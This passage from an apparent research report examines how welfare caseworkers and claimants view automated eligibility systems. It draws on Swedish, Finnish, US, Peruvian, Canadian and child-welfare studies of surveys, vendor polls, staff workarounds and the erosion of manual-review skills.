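Swedish municipalities are useful to compare because they have automated the same benefit, social assistance, in different ways. In 2021 researchers interviewed 17 managers, quality specialists, caseworkers and job coaches in two municipalities of under 50,000 people, which they called Västerby and Sydstad. The caseworkers decide claims, and the job coaches help claimants find work. The researchers interviewed managers individually but caseworkers and coaches in groups, where people may hesitate to contradict a colleague.

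Managers in both places argued for automation mainly because it saved time, though they also gave other reasons, including more uniform decisions. Few people claimed that it improved service quality.

In Västerby, where the software suggests decisions, the time saved went into handling more applications and into "activation", or efforts to move unemployed claimants towards work. A new applicant ideally sees a job coach within a day, instead of after several weeks. One caseworker said that each of them now handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 in other municipalities. Caseworkers there now rarely meet claimants. One welcomed this because refusing someone money face to face had often led to conflict, but it also means claimants have little chance to tell a caseworker in person that a decision is wrong.

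Sydstad wanted its caseworkers to use the time they saved to spend 30 percent of their working hours with claimants. Its software only copied electronic applications into the case system, and the caseworkers still assessed them. They were pleased with the lighter paperwork, but one of them said that the robot had made no difference. The caseworkers said that most of the time saved came from no longer asking every claimant for every document, which an office could do without software.

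The extra meetings were less popular. Caseworkers felt under pressure to see every claimant once a month, even those they could easily keep up with by email. When they asked what the meetings were for, managers told them they would work it out as they went along. An interviewer who asked only whether they liked the new arrangements might have recorded a yes and missed these complaints.

### Resignations in Kungsbacka

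Some caseworkers objected much more strongly. In Kungsbacka, Sweden, 12 of the 16 social workers left in protest in 2018 when the town introduced the "Trelleborg model", Trelleborg's way of automating social assistance, according to *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. Some later came back, but most did not.

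Inger Grahn, a local representative of their union, gave AlgorithmWatch two reasons: the model, or at least its automated part, might be illegal, and it required a major reorganization. By early 2020 Kungsbacka had still not introduced full automation, so the twelve were rejecting a plan without having worked alongside a robot. It is hard to tell how much they objected to the software and how much to the reorganization.

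Part of the plan was harsh in a way that did not depend on software, and a social worker could object to it without having any opinion about automation. A complaint to IVO, Sweden's health and social care inspectorate, quoted the town as telling people already receiving assistance that once the electronic system started, it would refuse any application that was not filled in entirely correctly. The responsible board replied that its way of working was within the law.

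The number of resignations comes from AlgorithmWatch's reporting, and a union official, not the people who left, gave the reasons. There is better evidence that the worry went beyond one town. The union's congress decided in 2018 to press for a scientific study of the Trelleborg model because members were uneasy about what automation would do to social work. The union and Lund University's School of Social Work paid for the resulting study, Svensson (2019). The union had an interest in what the study found, as did the municipalities that promoted the model.

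Some caseworkers resisted automation without resigning. *‘It Is Always an Individual Assessment’* describes a Swedish municipality where caseworkers who handled income support resisted their managers' ambitions to automate it. As the title suggests, they thought each case needed individual assessment, even though income support is strictly regulated and should therefore, in theory, be easy to automate.

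### Task, rank and the lack of an alternative

Swedish caseworkers who handle social assistance disagree about automating it, so the type of task can't fully explain their views. Caseworkers in Västerby accepted software that suggests decisions, while those in Kungsbacka walked out before they had it. One reason for the difference is that social assistance involves both arithmetic, such as adding up income and rent, and judgment about individual needs, which the law leaves to caseworkers. An office can choose which of the two to treat as the real job.

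Finland has gone a long way towards treating decisions on basic social assistance as arithmetic. In 2017 it moved this benefit from municipal welfare offices to Kela, the national benefits agency, which processes applications centrally and without meeting the applicant. *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) examines government bills and six versions of the benefit's guidelines, but does not include staff interviews. It looks closely at the rule for cutting the benefit when someone refuses work. The law allowed a first cut of up to 20 percent and required an assessment of whether the cut would be unreasonable. Smaller cuts were meant to be possible, but in practice Kela applied flat rates.

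Kela revised its guidelines 288 times between 2017 and July 2025, and some passages explicitly tell staff to use discretion. Tuomola and Saikkonen argue that such instructions fit poorly into a system built for processing claims in bulk, and may weaken both the assessment and accountability for it. Their study cannot show how Kela's officials feel about this, but it does show that whether a decision counts as routine depends partly on how an agency organizes it. A later interviewer might find that officials consider automation suitable for their "rule-based" work, even though earlier automation made the work rule-based.

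Putri and Syahrina's *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (2026) supports the task explanation. It reviewed 21 empirical studies from different parts of government and concluded that officials lose more discretion to automation where decisions were already standardized. Labour market agencies lost the most discretion, while police officers kept the most. But the review covered what happened to officials' discretion, not whether they minded. It also grouped benefits with social services, so it cannot test Huynh's split between them. Nineteen of the 21 studies came from Europe, Australia or the United States, including six from Sweden.

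In some offices, rank seems to affect how people view automation. The custody manager and the custody specialist whom Huynh interviewed worked for the same Danish agency on the same kind of case. The manager hoped that software would track how long each caseworker spent on each step, and that chatbots would take the first contact with clients who might be abusive. The specialist, unlike the manager, would have to carry out decisions she thought were wrong. She feared having to grant visits to violent parents who met the formal criteria, because a fully automated process would not let her delay the case to gather more evidence.

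Toll and colleagues (2022), whose study of one Swedish municipality Huynh summarizes, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. The group in charge of digitalization was optimistic about automation, the IT department was undecided, and the staff who dealt with citizens were pessimistic. But rank made no real difference in Chile, and among Huynh's benefits staff the manager was the one who raised the problem of decisions that nobody can explain. Rank probably matters most where automation gives managers a better view of the work by taking choices away from the people doing it, and Chilean analysts had few such choices to begin with.

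The remaining explanation is that people approve of automation once they can no longer manage without it. The Estonian family benefits team, with 200,000 applications a year, could not go back to paper, and a Västerby caseworker with 160 households could not go back to interviewing all of them. Both approved of automation, while most of the staff in Kungsbacka, where manual work was still the norm, objected to it. This fits the idea of an adaptive preference rather well.

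The lack of an alternative does not explain every case. Caseworkers in Sydstad's study still assessed every claim themselves, without the software, yet they viewed it positively. Their managers had involved them from the start through workshops. Services staff in Huynh's study could also still work by hand, and they too liked software that gathered records for them. Caseworkers generally seem to welcome help with paperwork whether or not they have an alternative. Lacking one may matter more to whether they accept software that proposes the decision itself.

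These explanations are hard to separate because they tend to apply to the same benefits. Benefits with clear rules are automated first, so their manual review disappeared longest ago. To separate the explanations, a researcher would want to interview the same caseworkers before automation, a year later and several years later, including those who had left by then.

### Staff who left, and reasons that came from above

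Departures can change the level of support in an office without anyone changing their mind. If the four social workers who stayed in Kungsbacka had favoured the new model all along, an interviewer would have found 4 out of 16 in favour before the protest and 4 out of 4 just after it, before any replacements arrived.

Something like this may have happened in the offices that gave favourable accounts. A caseworker in Västerby said that some colleagues who wanted to work more closely with claimants had left, and the researchers did not interview them. The Eticas Foundation, a group that audits algorithms, reports that the municipality of Trelleborg cut its caseworkers from 11 to 3 after automating. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found that automation there had a positive effect on how officials used their discretion, mainly in ethical, democratic and professional terms. That may well be true of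 those who remained, but the views of the other eight are unknown, and some of them may have left for reasons unrelated to software.

New recruits add to the effect because they apply for the job as it is now. Someone who wants to spend the day talking to claimants is unlikely to apply to Västerby as a caseworker, but might apply as a job coach.

Interviewees may also repeat reasons they have heard from their employer. A programme run by the consultancy PwC and the Swedish association of local authorities promoted software robots in more than 20 municipalities. Its selling point, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities introduce robots to help social workers*, was that robots would free up time for social workers to help people find jobs. Managers in Västerby and Sydstad gave very similar reasons, and a Sydstad manager said they had told staff the same thing. A caseworker who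 tells a researcher that automation frees up time for claimants may therefore be describing her own experience or repeating what her managers told her.

A caseworker who repeats an employer's reason may still be right, but remarks that go against the official line are more informative because a caseworker gains nothing by making them up. The Sydstad caseworker who said the robot had made no difference is more convincing on that point than a manager who praised it. Praise for automation is likewise more convincing from someone who is otherwise critical, such as the disability specialist who insists on home visits but is grateful for the database.

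Interviews are least reliable for showing how often officials defer to a tool. Thea Snow interviewed frontline officials about how they used algorithmic tools. According to a summary in The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing*, most combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it. This is encouraging and matches what Huynh's interviewees said about themselves. But officials know that they are supposed to use their own judgement, and anyone who accepted a wrong result without noticing could not have reported it.

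## Surveys of caseworkers and of claimants

Unlike nine or ten interviews, a survey can show how many officials share a view, if it reaches the right people and asks something they could reasonably answer either way. In one recent US survey, 95 percent of frontline staff expected automation to benefit them in their jobs, but the company that ran the survey sells income data to their agencies.

### The 95 percent

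Equifax (2025) surveyed 500 federal, state and local government workers in August and September 2025 for its first Social Services Outlook Index. They worked on programs such as SNAP, Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) and cash assistance. In its press release, Equifax does not separate staff who decide claims from those who only help people apply, or explain how it found them. It calls the sample "statistically significant", a term that applies to results rather than samples. The survey's usefulness depends on whether these 500 people resemble others who do the same work.

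The 95 percent figure appeared in early 2026 in Federal News Network's *Empowering public service*, an article by David Turner, who heads Equifax's government business. Turner also reports that 96 percent thought new technology would free up time for people rather than paperwork. Neither the article nor the press release includes the wording of these questions.

Respondents agreed with nearly everything else too. All of them expected their work to become more efficient in the coming year, 98 percent thought a shared application form would help, and 99 percent saw a benefit for claimants in having one caseworker across several programs. Answers this uniform make it hard to tell enthusiasm from mild approval. Equifax does break down the answers to one question. Of the 97 percent who felt confident about helping applicants with several sources of income, almost half were only "somewhat" confident.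 The 95 percent may likewise include many people who expect automation to help only a little.

Respondents showed less support for automation when they had to choose among concerns. Asked to pick their top three from a list of seven, 49 percent chose changing policies, 41 percent chose insufficient staffing and 41 percent chose lack of automation. Their most popular suggestion for working more efficiently was to simplify the eligibility and documentation requirements, which an agency could do without buying anything.

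Only 57 percent said that advances in data and technology would make their work more efficient in 2026. Equifax (2025) words this result differently in an infographic, which refers to advances in automation "as well as more access to data and technology". If the questionnaire asked about all three together, a caseworker who wanted better wage records but distrusted automated decisions would have counted as supporting each one.

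Equifax owns the Work Number, the wage database that many eligibility systems use. Two months before the survey began, Equifax (2025) launched a product that adds bank deposits and self-reported earnings, aimed at agencies that struggle to verify income from gig work. In the survey, 98 percent of staff said they expected more applicants with several sources of income. Equifax's commercial interests are likely to influence which questions it asks and which answers it publicizes. The poll may still be honest, and the staff's complaints about paperwork match what officials said in Chile and Sweden.

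This is easier to see in an earlier poll because its questions are published. Equifax's *Timely Delivery of Social Service Benefits* asked government employees for the "top benefits of a configurable solution" that would alert them to changes in a claimant's life. That question gave employees no way to say they expected most of the alerts to be false alarms.

Market Connections' *Reducing Friction, Increasing Impact* (2025), which Equifax sponsored, is more informative. It surveyed 250 government staff involved in verifying income. Asked what they needed most in a modern "income verification solution", 79 percent chose help with automated income calculations. But only 23 percent said their agency was very or extremely motivated to adopt a product for verifying alternative income, such as freelance earnings. That figure deserves extra weight because it does not suit the sponsor. In the same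 report, one state eligibility specialist said that intake interviews meant to last up to an hour could easily take two, because applicants often did not know how to track their own income.

### Surveys without a vendor behind them

The nearest independent survey is of social workers, most of whom do not decide benefit claims. Moritz Center (2026), a national survey from the University of Texas, found that nearly two-thirds of respondents used AI tools. But using a tool to draft notes is very different from accepting its decision about a family's food assistance.

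Some staff who handle claims have complained. According to Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some Department of Veterans Affairs employees had reported claims technology producing incorrect information. This account is second-hand, and nobody knows how many employees would agree. Researchers could find out by surveying staff on how often they had seen a wrong result in the past month.

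State agencies, rather than their caseworkers, answered a better survey. The Urban Institute, a research organization, and the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents the agencies, contacted all 50 state SNAP agencies between 19 May and 5 June 2026. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 39 replied. Of these, 32 were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. Sixteen were already introducing tools that flag high-risk cases for review, and 15 more were considering them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* names Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia among the states that have invested in AI to analyze cases.

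Agencies have a financial reason for their interest in automation. States with high payment error rates will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, from October 2027 at the earliest, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed*. An agency director may want a flagging tool mainly to avoid that cost, while a caseworker may want one to finish work on time.

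Besides software, almost all the agencies were using or considering new training and revised interview questions, and 22 had increased staffing or were considering it. Fifteen said they had reduced their focus on paying benefits on time to concentrate on payment accuracy. Automation may well save time on each case, but claimants in those states may not benefit from the time saved.

APHSA also has commercial ties. Its magazine, *Policy & Practice* (2026), lists "strategic industry partners" and prints their articles about verification. But APHSA reports how many agencies replied and separates those using a tool from those considering one, so readers can check its headline figures against the detail.

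### Usefulness, ease of use and correct decisions

Researchers who study why employees take up new software often use the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis set out in 1989. The model starts with how much people believe a system would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and how much effort they believe it would spare them (perceived ease of use). Together, these beliefs shape people's attitude to the system, which predicts whether they intend to use it, and that intention predicts whether they do. Later versions add the influence of colleagues and support from the employer, and account for whether use is voluntary.

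An agency about to buy software has good reason to measure these beliefs, because caseworkers who find a screen confusing may avoid it or enter data badly. But neither belief is evidence that the system decides claims correctly.

Suppose Denise Harmon's state tests two eligibility systems that have identical screens and return a result in ten seconds. One awards her the correct $431 a month, while the other omits the earned-income deduction and awards $215. Caseworkers who see only the final amount would rate the two systems as equally useful and easy to use, and would rate the faulty one higher if its menus were slightly clearer.

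"Performance at work" also depends on what managers reward. The technician in Chile had five days to deliver results, and any program that met the deadline would have felt useful. A caseworker whose manager counts closed files can truthfully call a system useful even if it closes some wrongly.

*Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two US county agencies, used the acceptance model to examine software for screening decisions. It found that practitioners' views of the tool's usefulness depended partly on how the agency had implemented and communicated it, and on their own role. Good training could therefore raise a tool's usefulness score without changing its results.

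Surveys would be better if they asked staff directly whether they think the results are accurate, but researchers would still have to compare the answers with the system's actual accuracy, as some experiments do.

### How much accuracy claimants would give up for speed

Caseworkers often argue that automation helps claimants by getting them a decision sooner. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies, with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether claimants agree.

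The first study used a representative US sample of 987 people, about a fifth of whom were receiving welfare benefits. Participants imagined that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 percent more wrongful denials. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

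Half the participants answered for themselves. On average, they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful denials for each week saved. Claimants were 5.9 points less willing on the scale than non-claimants to use the AI. In the other half, claimants and non-claimants guessed each other's answers, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points.

The British study recruited 1,462 people, 48 percent of them claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Participants would accept 5 percentage points more wrongful denials for each week saved, about twice the US figure. One possible reason is that the British scenario started from a four-week wait, so each week saved was a quarter of the delay instead of an eighth, as in the US study. Claimants were again more reluctant, by 5.7 points. Participants slightly preferred a public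 servant to an AI that was equally fast and accurate. Telling them that claimants could appeal to a human official made no significant difference to their preferences.

Dong and colleagues paid the British participants a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group. Claimants guessed non-claimants' answers almost exactly, but non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Non-claimants who knew claimants personally, or had once claimed other benefits, did not guess detectably better. The researchers did not test caseworkers, but this result is a reason to doubt that caseworkers know what claimants want just from meeting many of them.

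The third study asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between pairs of AI programs. The main difference between the groups was that claimants, the people who actually wait for benefits, valued speed less. Halving a 40-day wait made them 11 percentage points more likely to choose a program, compared with 19 points for non-claimants. Both groups cared far more about wrongful denials, though claimants gave them slightly less weight than non-claimants did. It is unclear why claimants valued speed less, but an agency that justifies automation to them mainly by its speed may overestimate how much they want it.

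The first two studies measured a gap of about six points on a 100-point scale, and claimants too became more willing to use the AI as it got faster. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary for the public, can make the gap sound larger than it was, because it states that recipients reject AI-supported decisions "significantly more often". Participants came from an online panel, which leaves out claimants who struggle with computers.

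The scenarios also put the AI at a disadvantage, because it was never more accurate than the public servant and, in the US sample, was always less accurate. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that humans also make errors and that AI does not always make more. Their results are a guide to how people view a fast but less accurate system. Respondents might have viewed a rules engine much more favorably if it made fewer mistakes than a tired caseworker.

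### Applicants who would rather not see a caseworker

Hetling, Watson and Horgan (2014), in *We Live in a Technological Era, Whether You Like It or Not*, asked low-income adults in New Jersey who might claim cash assistance about applying for it online. Many preferred an online application to an interview with a caseworker.

Hetling explains in The Society Pages that 37 clients of an adult learning center completed a mock application and then discussed it in five groups. They liked the speed and convenience of the online form. Some expected less embarrassment and fewer unpleasant encounters with officials. Others pointed out that the form records the date of submission, which makes it harder for an office to delay the paperwork. These are good reasons, and a survey that asked only about speed and accuracy would have missed most of them.

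The participants also saw drawbacks to applying online. No one would argue on their behalf, and most groups thought a website would serve people badly in an emergency. Almost everyone wanted applicants to have a choice between applying online and going to the office.

However, someone who prefers to enter her income in an online form at home may still want a person to decide the claim. The study also predates today's language models by about a decade.

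Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, had ten SNAP applicants, all of whom had been refused at least once, try an assistant built on a language model that explained the program's rules. Some expected to feel less watched by it than by a caseworker and to speak more freely. But the researchers noted that participants often preferred caseworkers or AI without clear evidence about how well either performed. The ten came from an online forum and rated their own digital skills highly. By contrast, when AARP, an organization for older Americans, interviewed 14 people aged 50 to 64 on Medicaid or SNAP in October 2025, most preferred to get information in person or by mail.

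### The comparison behind the answer

Small changes in a description can reverse people's answers about automation. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of how the government handles welfare claims, taxes and bail decisions. When the description had AI doing routine work and listed the benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work. Other participants read about the same benefits plus one paragraph on a risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. With any of these paragraphs, average trust was lower than when officials did the work, and about two-thirds of those who read one wanted the state to use less AI. The participants were members of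 the public, but wording probably affects caseworkers' answers too.

The alternative on offer matters as much as the description. Imagine a survey that asks caseworkers in an office with a long backlog, "Would you rather have an automated eligibility system or carry on working through files by hand?" The manual option comes with all the vacancies and unpaid overtime. To show how much this can matter, here are invented rankings from 100 caseworkers:

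| Caseworkers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Manual review, fully staffed | Automation, current staffing | Manual review, current staffing |
| 35 | Automation, current staffing | Manual review, fully staffed | Manual review, current staffing |
| 5 | Manual review, fully staffed | Manual review, current staffing | Automation, current staffing |

Of the 100, 95 choose automation if the survey leaves out the option of a fully staffed office, but 65 choose manual review if that option is included, even though their preferences haven't changed. Equifax's respondents may not think this way, but as many of them worried about staffing as about a lack of automation, so the possibility is worth testing.

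A fairer question would hold staffing costs, waiting times and errors constant, for example:

> Your agency can afford one of two changes next year. They cost the same, and either one would cut the average wait for a decision from 30 days to 15. Under A, the agency would hire more caseworkers, who would read each file and work out eligibility themselves, with the same access to wage records as now. Under B, it would install software that proposes a decision for a caseworker to confirm, and the number of caseworkers would stay the same. In a trial, independent reviewers found 20 wrongful denials per 1,000 claims under each option. Do you prefer A, do you prefer B, do you have no preference, or are you unsure?

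Researchers could vary the number of wrongful denials under B, much as Dong and colleagues did for their AI programs, to see how many more wrongful denials caseworkers would tolerate to have the software. They should also swap the order of the options and ask separately about software that only collects records, which even the skeptical services staff in Estonia liked. Claimants could answer the same question and also be asked whether they could reach a person when something went wrong.

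An agency might object that it will never have the money for option A. If that is true, its caseworkers are sensible to choose software over a backlog, but their choice reflects the agency's budget as well as the merits of manual review.

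## Observation of daily work with the systems

A caseworker can truthfully say in a survey that she likes her software without mentioning that she sometimes knowingly enters a slightly inaccurate figure because the correct one would produce the wrong decision. Researchers tend to learn about such habits only after spending time in an office or reading its records. Field studies in Peru, Canada and the United States have found a good deal of this hidden work.

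### Household surveys in Peru

Peru uses a national household registry called SISFOH to direct its social programs to the poor. *Posibilidades y limitaciones de la eficiencia de la gestión de la focalización* (García, Cerna and Puémape, 2018) describes how the work is divided. A family applies at a municipal office, whose staff help with the application, survey the household, record its living conditions on a standard form and send the data to the social inclusion ministry. The ministry checks the form against other government databases, and an algorithm classifies the household by how poor it is. The classification normally lasts three years. Municipal staff do not decide claims, but the classification depends heavily on what they write down.

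Cerna, Puémape and García (2016) studied one urban and one rural office in Arequipa, a region of Peru where the same form has to work in very different places. Arequipa is one of the country's least poor regions, with a poverty rate below 10 percent, yet about half the people in its province of La Unión are poor. The staff did not know exactly how the system worked, so they developed what the researchers call "theories" about it, which guided how they collected data and dealt with applicants.

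*Making the eyes of the state* (Cerna-Aragon and García, 2025) found that municipal staff were short of resources and constrained by the system's regulations and technology. They had to bend the system's rules and find workarounds to make it work for local conditions.

Suppose a municipal worker believes that a refrigerator on the form counts heavily against a family. She visits a widow whose refrigerator has been broken for years and, because the form has no box for "broken", leaves it off. This puts false information into a government registry, and it helps the widow only if the worker's theory is right.

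Local knowledge can correct a crude form, but it can also bring back the favoritism that a registry is supposed to prevent. According to García and colleagues, before Peru's public health insurance used SISFOH, untrained health workers judged who was too poor to pay, and some showed racial or gender prejudice. Field researchers can describe how staff bend a rule, but they would need to check the forms against the households to find out whether bending it makes classifications more accurate.

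Mistakes on the forms matter because they carry through to the algorithm's result. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites research by Lorena Alcázar on systematic errors in the forms. The Pulitzer Center describes a newer directive that lets anyone report household data that look altered, incomplete or false, and requires the registry agency to verify the information before a decision that could end someone's support. The directive does not change the algorithm. A municipal worker who leaves a broken refrigerator off the form would now risk a complaint, though the form would still have no box to show that it is broken.

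### Getting the right answer out of the software in Ontario

In *Displacement as Regulation*, Raso (2017) studied caseworkers at Ontario Works, the Canadian province's social assistance program, after it introduced new case management software. Such software can reduce caseworkers to data entry clerks, but Raso found that these caseworkers still decided claims by becoming experts at data entry. They learned to translate a client's circumstances into entries that would produce a decision closer to their own view of the client's needs and of the law.

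A caseworker can count Denise Harmon's overtime shift or leave it out, depending on whether she thinks Harmon should qualify. Some choices like this are ordinary discretion and others come close to falsifying the file, and it may be hard to say where one becomes the other.

Caseworkers called this "manipulating the system". Their colleagues all knew about it, but program managers, auditors and claimants could not see it. An agency that counted overrides would find none in these cases, because the caseworker accepts a result that she arranged herself. A manager in Ontario could therefore conclude from the records that caseworkers almost never disagreed with the software. In contrast, the Chilean officials who forced Death Grant applications through left a support ticket.

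Workarounds make a stated preference for software harder to interpret. A caseworker who says she prefers it to manual review may be thinking of software whose results she has learned to influence, in which case she has kept more of manual review than her answer suggests. Her workaround also keeps the people who maintain the software from hearing about the rule that gave her trouble, so the rule will cause the same trouble for a colleague who doesn't know the workaround.

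The outcome of a claim can depend on which caseworker handles it. Raso's caseworkers were trying to meet clients' needs as they understood them, but someone who can steer a claim towards approval could also steer it towards refusal without the claimant knowing. The sums were small but vital. A few years later, a single adult on Ontario Works still received only $733 a month, according to The Monitor's *Centralize, digitize, privatize*.

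### Repair work in a child welfare agency

The most detailed fieldwork comes from child welfare, where staff make decisions about children's safety and care rather than check incomes against a limit. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years studying a private non-profit agency that Wisconsin pays to serve families after an investigation has confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena sat in on 80 team meetings, each lasting 60 or 90 minutes, and then interviewed 20 staff members.

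One of the agency's tools, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), resembles a benefits system because it sets a payment. It began as a 104-item questionnaire that helped professionals discuss what a child needed. The state now feeds the answers into an algorithm that recommends mental health services, the level of foster home from 1 to 5, and how much to pay the foster parents. Caseworkers fill in the questionnaire when a child arrives or moves, and again every six months.

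The payment depends on the child's recent behavior, so foster parents who take a child to therapy and help the child settle down can expect less money at the next assessment. The algorithm also does not account for predictable future needs. One child became severely depressed every holiday season, and a foster parent had to quit work each time to provide care. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. At other times the algorithm recommended a residential center that had no free places, and staff changed the scores to fit a home that had space.

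Saxena and Guha call this "repair work", the extra effort staff put in to get a decision process working again after a tool has disrupted it. Experienced caseworkers taught newer ones how to adjust scores without raising suspicion. A program director objected to the idea that they were gaming the algorithm. She argued that CANS was basically policy, and that staff had to "bend it however necessary" so that families got what they needed.

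That fairly describes what Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats have always done, but here it had side effects. Some foster parents pressed caseworkers for higher scores because a previous child had brought in $1,500. Exaggerated scores also led to children getting therapy they did not need, paid for by an agency short of money. Data specialists at the agency pointed to several cases in which payments kept rising, although policymakers had expected better care to bring them down. The altered scores stayed in the records, and anyone who later used them to evaluate CANS or train another algorithm would mistake them for real assessments.

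A survey asking staff what they thought of the agency's algorithms might have missed most of this. All the participants recognized the questionnaires, but what frustrated them was the automated parts, which they did not think of as algorithms. Saxena and Guha uncovered the problems by asking about particular frustrations, including ones they had noticed in meetings.

Staff objected to some tools but liked 7ei, which the agency had developed itself. A team discusses a child under seven headings, such as relationships and reactions to trauma, and scores each one. Supervisors then track how the scores change over the course of a case. The tool does not predict anything or set a payment. One supervisor said she got the most out of the conversations it prompted.

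Saxena and Guha report that 7ei led to better outcomes for families, but their evidence comes from staff accounts and their own observations, without a comparison group. The agency also introduced the tool alongside extensive training, specialist supervision and regular meetings, which caseworkers might have welcomed just as much without the tool. Still, the contrast between 7ei and CANS is a good reason not to treat complaints about one system as hostility to software in general.

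Only two of the study's 20 interviewees were case managers, the staff who visit families, because most people in that job quit within two years and the researchers wanted experienced participants. Newcomers may well defer to the tools more. Observers also miss what happens outside meetings. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) reports a computer analysis of caseworkers' written notes at an agency serving about 900 families. The analysis found patterns of work, some of it beyond anyone's job duties, that earlier fieldwork at the same agency had not uncovered.

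### Call screeners and miscalculated scores

Researchers can also use records to see what people do when a tool is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call screeners decide which reports to investigate. A tool shows the screeners a score for the risk to the child. Some of the displayed scores were miscalculated, which created something close to an experiment during the office's ordinary work.

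The screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they used experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

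This is encouraging evidence about human review, and better than a screener's own assurance that she uses her judgment. It does not show that screeners recognized each wrong score as an error. A screener who had already formed a view from the phone call would tend to disagree with a wrong score more often than with a correct one, without suspecting a miscalculation. Screeners could also have missed most of the errors and still been less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones.

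Screeners could compare the score with other information. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, is the best-known user of such a tool. Before the county introduced it, its screeners already had the caller's account and direct access to administrative records on the family, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021).

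Saxena and Guha summarize other research on the Allegheny screeners. One team found that the tool's recommendations alone would have been racially biased, and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding them. Another found that the county had told screeners very little about how the tool worked, so they made a game of guessing, much as the Peruvian staff came up with theories.

### What carries over to benefit claims

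In principle, a benefits caseworker's errors should be easier to find than a child-welfare screener's. The law usually determines the answer to a benefit claim once someone has established the facts, while a screener may never learn whether the prediction in a risk score was right. But a mistake about a child's safety can be fatal, so screeners have a strong reason to check information beyond the score, and few people would expect caseworkers to be as vigilant about an earned-income deduction.

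The Wisconsin teams also had more time. They could spend an hour or more on one child, which a Västerby caseworker responsible for 160 households could not do. Timothy Scott, a professor of social work, argues in a *CT Mirror* opinion piece that Connecticut's benefits offices judge staff by dashboards of call times and backlogs, so a caseworker who stays on the phone to help with a failed upload could hurt her own numbers. His article is not a study, but the pressure it describes resembles that of the five-day target in Chile.

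Benefits caseworkers therefore may not catch wrong results as often as call screeners do. Screeners were able to disagree with the score because they had information about the family from other sources, and benefits caseworkers probably need the same to disagree with a result. A caseworker who has interviewed the claimant has such information, but one who starts from the results page does not.

Repair work probably happens with eligibility systems too, since Ontario's caseworkers did something similar with social assistance. Staff who cannot change a tool's output, or would have to justify changing it, can often change its input instead. To do that well, they have to know what the output should have been.

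### From Bainbridge's control room to the benefits office

In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge (1983) explained why this knowledge may not last. She wrote about industrial plants where operators monitored an automatic process. Designers automate a task partly because people make mistakes, but they still leave people to step in when the system fails. An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and an understanding of the plant to work out what went wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced at running the process by hand. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the difficult parts harder.

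*Ironies of Public Service Automation* (Lindgren, 2023) applies Bainbridge's ideas to government services. Bainbridge's warning applies less strongly to a benefits office in some respects. Calculating a benefit requires no physical skill, and a caseworker who has forgotten the shelter deduction can look it up. The caseworker also has days to correct a claim, whereas a plant operator may have minutes to fix a problem.

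It applies more strongly in another respect, because a failing plant sets off alarms, while a wrongful denial looks like any other denial. Nobody asks the caseworker to take over, so she has to notice for herself that something is wrong. To do that, she needs a rough idea of what a household like Harmon's should receive, which she may have learned by working out hundreds of easy claims of the kind the software now handles.

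### How an office comes to depend on its software

Ortiz, the invented caseworker who caught Harmon's wrongful denial by reworking it on paper, can illustrate how dependence might develop. When the rules engine is new, Ortiz checks one claim in ten by hand. The results are nearly always right and the queue is long, so Ortiz soon checks only those that look odd. After three years, Ortiz has not worked out a full claim for months, and fewer results look odd. This could be because the software has improved or because Ortiz is out of practice, and it is hard for Ortiz to tell which.

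Meanwhile, the office hires people who have never worked out a claim by hand, and trains them on the screens because that is what the job now involves. If a third of the staff leave each year, regardless of experience, and recruits like these replace them, after four years only about 20 percent of the staff will have done manual review in that office. The office will then have lost most of its skill in manual review, even if no individual has forgotten anything.

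Turnover like this is realistic in some public services. Saxena and Guha cite research suggesting that a child welfare caseworker needs about two years to learn the job, which is roughly when most of them quit. Bainbridge saw the same danger in industry, where automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand and whose successors would lack their skills. Senior staff in Wisconsin passed their workarounds on to juniors, but an office that loses its senior staff quickly may lose the workarounds too.

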